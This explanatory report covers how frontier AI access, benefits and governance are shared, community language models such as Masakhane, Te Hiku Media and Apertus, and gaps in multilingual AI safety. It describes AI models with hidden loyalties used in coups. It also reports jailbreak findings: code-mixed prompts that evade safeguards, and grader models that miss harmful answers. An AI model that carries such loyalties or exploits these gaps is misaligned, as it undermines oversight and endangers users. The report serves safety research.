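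The security argument could justify limiting who can access a model's weights, who can use the model, or who has a say in decisions about it. It supports limiting access to the weights much better than limiting who has a say.

The case for keeping a model's weights in few hands is strong when the model has dangerous abilities. Nobody can recall a copy once it has been shared, and every place that stores one is another target for thieves. Much the same is true of detailed instructions for training such a model. But the case depends on what the model can do. A small program that transcribes Yoruba is of almost no use to an attacker, so security is no reason to withhold it.

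The case for restricting use depends on the task and the user. A provider can often block help with a cyberattack and still let a clinic translate its leaflets. Wider limits make sense when the provider cannot yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which was Anthropic's explanation for holding back Mythos Preview. Even then, nationality is a poor measure of risk, since the United States has criminals and Peru has competent hospital security teams. A government has some reason to prefer users it can take to its own courts, though a treaty could extend its legal reach to users abroad.

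People can have a say in decisions about a model without having a copy of it. Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies vote for the governments that control the weapons without seeing the designs, and a council of states could similarly set limits for AI developers.

A pause fails when someone capable of building the system breaks it. Uruguay has no frontier developer, so including it in such a council would add a negotiator but not a competitor who could break the pause. The premise that few parties agree more easily is therefore a weaker objection to the council than it might seem. More voters could still slow decisions, leak what they learn in briefings, or vote for looser access than is safe. Those risks justify security clearances and emergency powers, but not leaving most of the world unrepresented.

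Bostrom described two views of public debate about AI without deciding which was right. Technocrats might cite Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops as a reason to leave AI to scientific and political elites. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that AI is too important to leave to a few programmers, executives and officials.

Releasing the weights would not give people a voice either. Shevlane borrowed the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over what others may do. Someone in Manila who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as she likes, but no power over a neighbour who uses the same model for fraud. Releasing the weights also makes it harder for the community to make rules that bind them both.

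### Power without outside checks

The main objection to restricting frontier work is that the few who do it may abuse their position. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, 2025) examines the most extreme case, a coup. In the past, anyone who seized a state needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

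Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. An executive might secretly train a model to favour him, and the model might pass that loyalty on to its successors, including those a government later buys for its army. Or a small group might have sole access to the best systems and use them to plan a takeover or break into military networks. No such coup has happened, and the scenarios depend on AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people. But the last scenario is a direct result of keeping the strongest models in few hands.

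Their remedies therefore conflict with the simplest form of restriction. They want independent auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to powerful capabilities so that no group has them alone. Neither remedy requires public release. A legislature, a court and a rival company could all have access to a system closed to everyone else.

People who favour strict limits also worry about concentrated power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a long moratorium on dangerous AI development, lists authoritarian rule as a major risk of central control of computing. It also raises the question of how governments could centralise that control without becoming authoritarian.

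Open release might not make power more equal. Shevlane pointed out that when handcuffs became widely available, the police benefited most, because the law allows them to use handcuffs on other people. Likewise, an employee cannot put her boss under AI surveillance. This argument seems right for tools whose use depends on authority or large collections of data, but it is less convincing for tools such as a model that helps a reporter search thousands of leaked documents.

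Another reply is that outsiders can oversee a small group. Shevlane suggested that governments could tell AI companies which abilities to offer and to whom, much as they already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require companies to give outside researchers access, or let independent civil society bodies set the standards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators rather than developers run separate levels of access for learning, exploration and frontier work.

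Such oversight could restrain a company if inspectors had a legal right to enter its premises, publish their findings and stop a release. At present, as the United Nations panel reported, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Oversight does less to restrain a state. An American regulator may restrain Anthropic, but it belongs to a government whose power many other countries fear, and it doesn't answer to voters in Dhaka. Those voters would need inspectors from outside the United States, or an international body whose consent the developer had to obtain.

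*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty under which a single international consortium would develop advanced AI while a moratorium applied elsewhere. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental work that people do. States that would otherwise be left out could influence the work, though concerns about misuse might limit which researchers could join. The consortium would concentrate capability even more than today's companies do, so its safety would depend heavily on who could overrule its managers.

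### Sharing benefits without dangerous abilities

Many people who accept some restriction also want to make up for it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. It groups the options by whether a country receives resources, access to systems or money. The options differ in how much danger they spread and in what a recipient could keep if the provider stopped sharing.

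| What is shared | Examples | Danger of spreading harmful abilities | What the recipient could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, training methods, skilled staff | High for advanced methods and large amounts of computing power | Data, knowledge and any hardware already delivered |
| Access | Applications, interfaces, open-weight models | Low through a monitored interface, high for the weights of a dangerous model | Only downloaded weights |
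| Proceeds | Cash, shares in AI companies, a global development fund | Low, though money can buy chips | Money already paid, and shares unless someone freezes them |

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer, training and a commitment not to spread dangerous capabilities. A country might receive computers, engineers and medical software, but no system that could help design a pathogen. Benefits and dangers are harder to separate in general-purpose models. A poor country could use Mythos Preview's skill at writing software to build its industry, but the same skill makes the model dangerous.

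Proposals differ on who would decide what to give. Companies and the governments that host them could choose, which would be the easiest arrangement to start but would give recipients the least say. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop systems with money pooled from its member states and work with local businesses and governments to learn what people needed. Dennis and colleagues recommend a dedicated forum for discussing the options, and also want low- and middle-income countries represented in wider AI governance decisions.

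Providers would also have self-interested reasons to share benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as an incentive for states without frontier AI to join a safety treaty. Bostrom argued that competitors who expect to share in the winner's gains have less reason to put speed before safety. Dennis and colleagues add that states with frontier AI may use benefit sharing to strengthen alliances and expand the market for their own companies.

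Those motives are one reason for recipients to be wary. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use the benefits to pressure a weaker one into policies against its interests. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says such states must either adopt foreign systems, and risk dependency and coercion, or fall behind. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. If a country accepted help from either of them, the terms might change as the rivalry changed.

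Recipients may also doubt that the benefits will last. Bostrom noted that a developer's policy of openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI later, because the developer can end it at any time. The same is true of access through an interface. The monitoring and cut-off switch that make structured access safer also allow the provider to withdraw it for political reasons. A hospital that had organised its work around a foreign model would have little bargaining power if it lost access.

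Some kinds of sharing avoid most of this problem. Dennis and colleagues think interested donors could start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, both of which they consider low-risk. A donor cannot easily take back a fibre-optic cable. But the cable gives its owners no say in what the frontier companies build, and it is worth far less than a promised share in a transformed economy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open what recourse anyone would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke a promise on that scale.

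## The case for communities building their own systems

The third view of frontier AI is that a community should build its own systems, or at least own the parts it relies on most, so that it depends less on such promises. A company can stop consulting outsiders or dissolve its advisory board, but a community that owns a system doesn't need the company's invitation to help decide how it works.

Supporters want communities to own data, models and tests. A group that holds its own recordings can refuse to share them or set terms for their use. A group with its own copy of a model can keep using it after a provider raises the price or withdraws the service. Tests matter because whoever writes them decides what counts as a good model, and a transcription program can score well overall while garbling one region's speech. Building systems also trains people, which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026)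 give in *Apertus 1.5* as one reason for Switzerland's public language models. They write that researchers who build such systems gain the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers.

People who hold this view can accept a local model somewhat weaker than the best available in exchange for control over it, much as a small country pays for its own broadcaster even though foreign television has bigger budgets. Masakhane, Te Hiku Media and Apertus all follow this reasoning, but different people control the result in each case.

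### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as an online community of African researchers. By the time Birhane and colleagues studied it, more than 400 people from over 20 countries had taken part. Nobody needed qualifications to join. Members voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between tasks, so one person might translate sentences, train a model and judge its output. The community produced 46 benchmarks, or standard tests, for machine translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

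According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, outside funders including the Lacuna Fund and Germany's development agency GIZ later paid for some projects. The hub now gives out grants itself. In May 2026 it opened a programme called LINGUA Africa with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) lists grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The hub received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and chose 26, Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported in August. By Microsoft's count, the 26 projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, with over 500 million speakers in 47 countries.

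For another round of grants in early 2026, the Masakhane hub required recipients to make all their data, models and code freely available, according to Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*. A farmers' cooperative in Mali could use a Bambara speech model from such a project without asking permission, but so could Google. African researchers choose the languages and build the systems, but they give up control over who profits from them.

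The hub hopes to give a billion Africans AI tools in their mother tongues by 2029, according to TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals to Integrate 50 African Languages*. Most of the figures above count grants, languages and speakers, and don't measure how well the tools will work, but the hub has begun to fund studies that could fill this gap. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) describes support for testing AI in real African settings instead of laboratories.

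### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps much tighter control. Five *iwi* (tribes) own it together. It started in 1990 as a radio station, and its archive of broadcasts became the basis of its speech technology. Only 4.3% of New Zealanders are fluent in te reo Māori, the Māori language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) reports that New Zealand's business ministry agreed to fund Te Hiku's language programme, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020. The data science project had only 11 people, nine of them Indigenous, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024).

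Te Hiku first trained its speech-to-text model on about 400 hours of audio, and later on about 5,000. The model's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10% on a test set Te Hiku made itself. The IEEE article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives 92% accuracy for te reo Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

Anyone who uses these models must accept a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence. It prohibits uses such as discrimination, and people who contributed recordings still own them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. According to ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the licence covers every partnership with an outside body, and Te Hiku expects each of its products to benefit Māori people. When the public broadcaster RNZ opened its archive to the project, Te Hiku also had to accept terms that ruled out any financial gain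 from the recordings and required a review of how well the tools handled dialect.

Leoni and colleagues describe how Te Hiku held back a new model even though it had a lower error rate, the usual measure of improvement. The old model lost text whenever a second person began to speak, so the team had trained the new one to handle changes of speaker. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models still spelled such words correctly, but the language specialists noticed that the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

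The specialists also found that the model confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense. They would have accepted that fault, because either word made a grammatical sentence, but they refused to release a model that could no longer recognize the speech of the tribes who owned it. The engineers suspected that 930 added hours of English had strengthened the model's link between the sound "h" and the letter. They added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The problem with regional speech shrank enough for the specialists to approve the model, and the error rate fell further. An outside company could have hired the same specialists, but it would have been free to release the model over their objections.

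### Apertus

Apertus is much larger. Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released the first version in September 2025. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues list more than 100 contributors to version 1.5, which appeared in July 2026 and added images and sound.

*Apertus* (2026) reports that the first version of the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The developers' earlier report, *Apertus* (2025), records tests in about 94 languages, so for most of the 1,800, nobody has shown that the model is useful.

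The Swiss institutions own the project and decide its priorities, but they publish the weights, code and training data. Anyone may use or change the model, even commercially, under the Apache 2.0 licence. After a year it had been downloaded more than four million times, and the team knew of at least 70 deployments, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses it for an in-house translation service, which keeps sensitive documents under the canton's control, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

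Xu and colleagues compared translations by the smaller Apertus models with those of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one, character by character. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Translation | Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
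| German to Romansh (standard form) | 56.0 | 65.7 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| English to Italian | 65.0 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| English to Swahili (Tanzania) | 53.2 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| English to Tamil | 46.0 | 40.8 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| English to Maasai | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.9 | 5.2 |

Apertus's clear success is Romansh, a language spoken by a small minority in the Swiss Alps. Version 1.0 already led Gemma 4, a model almost four times its size, by about 7 points. The developers then gave version 1.5 extra training in the varieties of Romansh, and the lead grew to 16 points. Apertus got worse at Swahili between the two versions. Swahili speakers can download the model for free under its open licence, but they had no part in deciding where the extra training went, because the licence leaves those priorities to the model's owners.

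### States and language communities

When governments talk about sovereignty, they usually mean that a ministry or an army can run AI without a foreign supplier's consent. A language community may want to decide for itself how anyone, including its own government, records and uses its speech. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* calls this *mana Māori motuhake*, or Māori self-determination, and treats it as a way of life based on Māori custom rather than a set of legal clauses. A state can gain independence from foreign suppliers without giving its minorities this kind of self-determination.

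Switzerland serves some of its minorities well. Romansh and Italian are national languages, and Italian speakers in Ticino have a cantonal government that can set up its own translation service. The country's tens of thousands of Tamil speakers, many from families who fled the civil war in Sri Lanka, have no such government. The smaller version of Apertus, the national model, became worse at translating into Tamil between versions 1.0 and 1.5. The developers may not have intended this, but they worked hardest on languages that matter to the Swiss state. A Tamil family in Zurich would get a better translation from Google's model than from Apertus.

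State money can also support a community's independence if the state lets the community keep control. New Zealand's government funds Papa Reo, but Te Hiku writes the licence. The programme also aims to help smaller Indigenous groups build speech tools and keep their own data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. But the seven years of funding run out around 2027, and the government can decline to renew the grant even though it cannot take the recordings.

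### Frontier models may already do better

Many people will use whichever system gives the best answers. ChatGPT already writes fluent te reo Māori, according to IEEE Spectrum, and no Māori organisation had to build it. Even on SwitzerlandQA, a test about Switzerland, Gemma 4 answered 77.8% of questions correctly, while Apertus 1.5 answered 69.8% correctly with more than twice as many parameters.

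Commercial users found a similar gap. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus 1.5 in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* describes a controlled test against GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family. Liip's Josef Kruckenberg told Swissinfo that Apertus had narrowed the gap but still lagged in faithfulness, the extent to which sources support each part of an answer. An engineer at another Swiss firm, which uses and likes Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

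For some small languages the result is reversed. Xu and colleagues also report scores for EuroLLM, a 22-billion-parameter model for European languages. It beat the larger Gemma 4 when translating from English into Estonian (60.9 to 49.3), Latvian (59.0 to 54.5) and Lithuanian (56.1 to 52.8), but scored only 9.8 into Tanzanian Swahili. A regional model can do very well in the languages its builders care about and very poorly in others.

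These tests mostly leave out the strongest closed models. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller Apertus 1.5 outperformed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google Translate on a set of especially hard translations, but it solved only about 12 of 911 examples (1.32%). The larger Apertus solved about six, and differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Since Gemma 4 is not a frontier model, frontier models probably lead Apertus in Swahili by more than the table shows. Every model in the table did badly in Maasai.

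Which system is better also depends on whose speech one tests. ChatGPT writes the standard te reo Māori of schools and national television, while Te Hiku's owners insist on the pronunciation of the far north. Peter-Lucas Jones, who leads Te Hiku, said in RNZ's 2024 announcement that its speech recognition was better than the big technology companies'. He gave no scores for the companies' systems, which have had two years to improve since.

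A community can also start from someone else's model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. A language group that retrains a good open-weight model on its own data may therefore get much closer to the frontier than it could by starting from nothing. The estimate covers the general ability of the leading open-weight models, so the lag may be different for Apertus or in Hausa. A group that builds on a foreign company's weights also can't control whether the company releases the next version.

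So the objection is mostly right for general questions in widely spoken languages, where a government that expects its own chatbot to beat the best foreign one will probably waste its money. The objection is much weaker for languages and dialects that large companies neglect.

### The chips and the cloud are still foreign

A community may own its data and model but still depend on foreign hardware and software. LINGUA Africa's grantees receive credits for American cloud services. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on the blog of the American chip designer Nvidia, describes how Te Hiku built its speech recogniser with Nvidia software. Even the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus uses Nvidia chips. Fear of losing access to foreign technology is one reason states want their own systems, but training a model locally removes only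 part of that risk.

Even partial independence from suppliers is useful. If a cloud provider cuts off a customer who has a copy of the model's weights, the customer can move to another provider. If a chip supplier refuses to sell more chips, the ones already installed keep working. A country under an embargo could therefore probably keep its existing services running for years, but it would struggle to train new models.

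Small models make this easier. The Apertus team has released 16 compact versions for modest computers, according to CSCS (2026), and the Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus locally to help prepare its newsletter. In New Zealand, the researcher behind another Māori voice model chose not to release it publicly and is discussing with three tribes how they might take guardianship of it. A company in Wellington has donated a year of computing power, the IEEE article reports. This arrangement doesn't involve a foreign cloud provider, but someone will have to pay for the computing power after the first year.

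### Duplicated effort

If every country and language group trains its own model, many will repeat the same expensive work and produce models that few people use. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) cites a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, admitted to Swissinfo that people disagree about the allocation.

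Downloads are a poor measure of a small language's needs. A perfect speech recogniser for a language with 5,000 speakers would never reach the top 1% by downloads. Work on data and tests is also rarely duplicated, because recordings of Luo do not replace recordings of Wolof. The objection is strongest when a state pays to train a large general model from scratch even though most of its citizens could use an existing one.

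Sharing reduces the waste of repeated work. AI Singapore adapted Apertus and several other models for its SEA-LION project, which serves Southeast Asian languages, and chose Apertus partly because it could see exactly what data the model was trained on. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects and found that most outside collaboration happened after release, when other people adapted the model. BigScience and a few other projects also opened earlier stages to outsiders. But sharing can conflict with ownership. When a group guards its recordings, as Te Hiku does, other communities will sometimes have to repeat similar work, and the group may reasonably think the protection is worth it.

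### More builders may mean more danger

Defenders of restriction worry about every additional holder of a dangerous model, and community projects could add many, especially if they publish their weights.

Most community-built systems produce nothing an attacker would want. A program that transcribes a Māori elder's speech on the radio cannot design a pathogen. General models such as Apertus need closer examination. Because retraining can remove a model's refusals, Xu and colleagues had to judge what Apertus could do without them. Before releasing version 1.5, the team manually examined risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. Under its policy, a single risk that was both likely and severe could stop the release. The developers were judging their own work, but they published more about it than most companies do.

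Apertus is currently safe to publish partly because it is weak, and its developers say they don't aim to compete with frontier models. If a public or community project did catch up with those models, the arguments for withholding Claude Mythos Preview would apply to it too, whoever owned it. The project would have to either keep its weights secret, so that others could no longer adapt them, or release abilities that nobody could take back. For now, large companies' leading open-weight models add far more risk than regional projects do, because those models are only months behind the closed ones.

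### Enough capacity to choose

Some African officials want independence without the cost of a frontier project. At a discussion during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, said that Africa could not remain a consumer of AI built elsewhere. According to the Rwandan news outlet KT Press, he added that not every country needs its own frontier model, but that each needs enough technical and institutional capacity to make "meaningful choices" about the systems that others deploy there.

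This would cost much less than training a large model, but a country would still need people who can test a foreign system in local languages, officials who can write contracts that allow a change of supplier, and a regulator able to refuse a product that fails. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said at the same event that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years. He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing, so that each African country would not have to build its own complete laboratory.

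Thigo's position meets several of the objections. A Kenyan hospital could use a foreign model for English records and a local speech recogniser for patients who speak Luo, and the health ministry could test both. It would duplicate little, and it would add no new frontier developer. It also leaves Kenya dependent on foreign companies for the most capable systems, with no say in how they are built. The ministry's power to refuse one of them would depend on having something else to use, such as an open-weight model that already runs on a server in Nairobi.

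## Whether leaving languages and cultures out makes AI less safe

According to the argument from knowledge, a Kenyan health ministry that tests a foreign model in Luo may find failures the developer missed, because the developer gave Luo speakers no say in what to test. Early studies found that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages. Developers have since replaced most of the models in those studies, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. On standard tests, the strongest closed models refuse harmful requests about equally well in the languages researchers have tried, while several open-weight models still do clearly worse outside English. Most of the world's languages have no published safety test.

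### How the gap arises

The gap starts with the training text. Swahili, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu each account for less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). Several hundred million people speak these four languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text.

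Models perform poorly in languages that are scarce in their training data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared six families of models. The raw versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scored almost 99% in the best-covered languages, but every family scored between 60% and 69% in the least-covered ones, where guessing would score 50%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered the scores further, and the drop was larger in languages with less text.

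Part of that later training teaches the model which requests to refuse. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, report that developers do this work mostly in English. They work at Cohere, which sells multilingual models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Developers then rely on the training to carry over to other languages. A model trained on many languages at once can infer connections between them, so what it learns in English may help it in Swahili (*Lost in Translation*, 2023). But the training doesn't always carry over. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrected a model's facts in English, but the corrections often failed to reach Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The paper warns that safety fixes made in English may fail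 to reach other languages in the same way.

Grading adds more errors. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model to judge whether an answer is safe. Peppin and colleagues expect these models to be less reliable judges in low-resource languages, because they were also trained on little text in those languages. Developers also use models to write training examples for other models, which helps most in the languages that models already write well.

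Most safety tests in other languages are translations of English ones. Peppin and colleagues note that a translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense, in which case a harmless answer isn't evidence that the model is safe. Even a perfect translation can miss what matters locally. For example, a prompt about American tax forms translated into flawless Swahili doesn't test how a model handles mobile-money fraud.

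Few speakers of these languages work as testers, so many of these errors go unnoticed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. Users like the labeller in Nairobi can't report the errors either, so the developer goes on believing that the safeguards work.

### How a good average hides the gap

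Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 99% of the time in English and 90% of the time in every other language. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any test with an uneven mix of languages. If 90% of the test prompts are in English, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If only half of the model's use is in English, the failure rate in use is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, almost three times as high, even though the developer has made no mistake and concealed nothing.

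The mix of languages also affects which repair looks worthwhile.

| | Failures on the test | Failures users meet |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| After removing every failure in English | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| After halving the failures in other languages | 1.4% | 3.0% |

A developer who wants the best test score would work on English, although users would gain five times as much from improvements in the other languages. Weighting the test by actual use would correct this without adding any prompts. Even then, a single score for "other languages" could hide a terrible result in one of them.

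### The joint test by nine public bodies

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed official attempt to measure the gap. Led by Singapore, AI safety institutes and government offices from nine members of an international network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. A grading model judged the answers, then human annotators checked them and made the final judgment.

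On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Swahili lagged behind English, but so did Mandarin and Japanese, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the gap. In some categories, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker's safety depended heavily on which model she used.

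The safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team examined 127 such prompts on which the English and Korean answers really differed. The trick had worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

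The most worrying result is that the grading model missed many unacceptable answers. The Japanese team checked 400 answers from each system. For one system, the human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers, of which the grading model had caught 41 and passed 40. An automatic test would have reported a failure rate of about 10% when the real rate was about 20%. For the other system, the grading model caught only 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so every serious error made the systems look safer. The annotators could see the grading model's verdicts as they worked, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

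Many of these errors occurred because a system began with a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the grading model rated the answer safe because of the warning. The Kenyan team found cases in which a system said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it in the same answer. The grading model also failed to recognise some refusals that began with "Samahani, siwezi", Swahili for "Sorry, I can't".

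Local knowledge also revealed faults in the test. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that some copyright prompts no longer tested anything under Canadian law because the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there in 2016.

The results are only indicative. The organisers took their figures from one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and some languages had only part of the prompt set. Both models dated from 2024, so the exercise is better evidence about how to test models than about how safe current systems are.

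### When people mix languages

Bilingual people often switch languages within a sentence. Many young people in Nairobi speak Sheng, which blends Swahili and English, and a test with one set of prompts in each language would never include it.

Banerjee and colleagues bring together four of their own studies from 2025. In one, about 9% of harmful requests got past the safeguards when the text was entirely in English, compared with about 69% when it mixed languages and above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The same weakness appeared in messages that ordinary users had written. The researchers traced it to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the answer. In mixed text, words such as "violence" lost influence to harmless words around them. A correction that restored that influence recovered about 80% of the lost safety without retraining the whole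 model.

Another of the four studies tested models with 3,150 prompts in ten languages and found more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. The researchers then located the small parts of each model most responsible for harmful answers in each language. They adjusted about 3% of the parameters, and safety improved in all ten languages with no loss of general ability. Both repairs take few resources, and a developer could apply either without giving anyone else a say in its decisions. The studies do not establish whether the newest frontier models still need them.

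### Languages that nobody can test yet

Azime and colleagues asked which African languages a future safety test should include. They sorted languages by how much text exists in them, how well a model translates into them, how many people speak them, and whether they are spoken in a country with a national AI policy. The testing consortium MLCommons supported the work with a grant to Masakhane.

| Category | Number of languages | Examples |
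|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tswana |
| Emerging | 33 | Luo, Wolof, Bambara, Tigrinya |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

More than 2,000 languages are spoken in Africa, so nearly all of them fall in the last row. "Ready" means ready for testing, and the ranking does not measure how safely any model behaves in Swahili or Luo.

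AI models' weaker performance in African languages shows why safety testing in those languages is difficult. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 on a set of seven tasks in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages, and Gemma 3 fell from 79.5 to 52.6. GPT-4o frequently failed to reply in the same language when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. A tester who gets an English reply to a Bambara question learns little about how safe the model is in Bambara. These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

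Researchers sensibly begin with languages in which translation and grading already work, so the languages with the weakest coverage will wait longest for a safety test. Coverage is also uneven for safety filters, which are separate programs that check what users write and what models answer. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African cultural settings, found that every family of filters did best in English. Two scored above 97 out of 100 in English, which *UbuntuGuard* calls a misleading guide to their performance in African languages.

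### Culture is a separate question

People who share a language may want different behaviour from a chatbot. Peppin and colleagues give the example of French annotations that draw on the history of France and overlook French speakers in Senegal or Québec, a gap that greater fluency in French would not correct.

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. People with different backgrounds raised different topics and favoured different models, so a developer's choice of raters affects which model is rated highest. Almost all the conversations were in English, which means language is unlikely to explain these differences. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the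 answers of 21 leading models did. This suggests that current models serve some tastes much better than others. But both projects measured which answers people like, and a disliked answer may still be safe, so the size of these differences doesn't show how much harm they cause.

Some differences between languages seem to be only a matter of manners, such as the tendency of models in the joint test to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which the annotators explained as politeness. Other differences are closer to harm. A study that Banerjee and colleagues summarise covered 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including migration, religion and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Training the models on the annotators' preferences made such answers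 substantially rarer, which a translated list of banned words would not have done.

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute tried to measure the effects of language and local setting separately. Native Korean speakers took 670 dangerous English prompts with American settings and produced three more versions of each: the American setting in Korean, a Korean setting in English, and a Korean setting in Korean. For the Korean settings, they replaced American agencies, places and people with Korean equivalents. The researchers expected the Korean settings to weaken the models' safeguards, because developers had trained most of the models mainly on Western examples.

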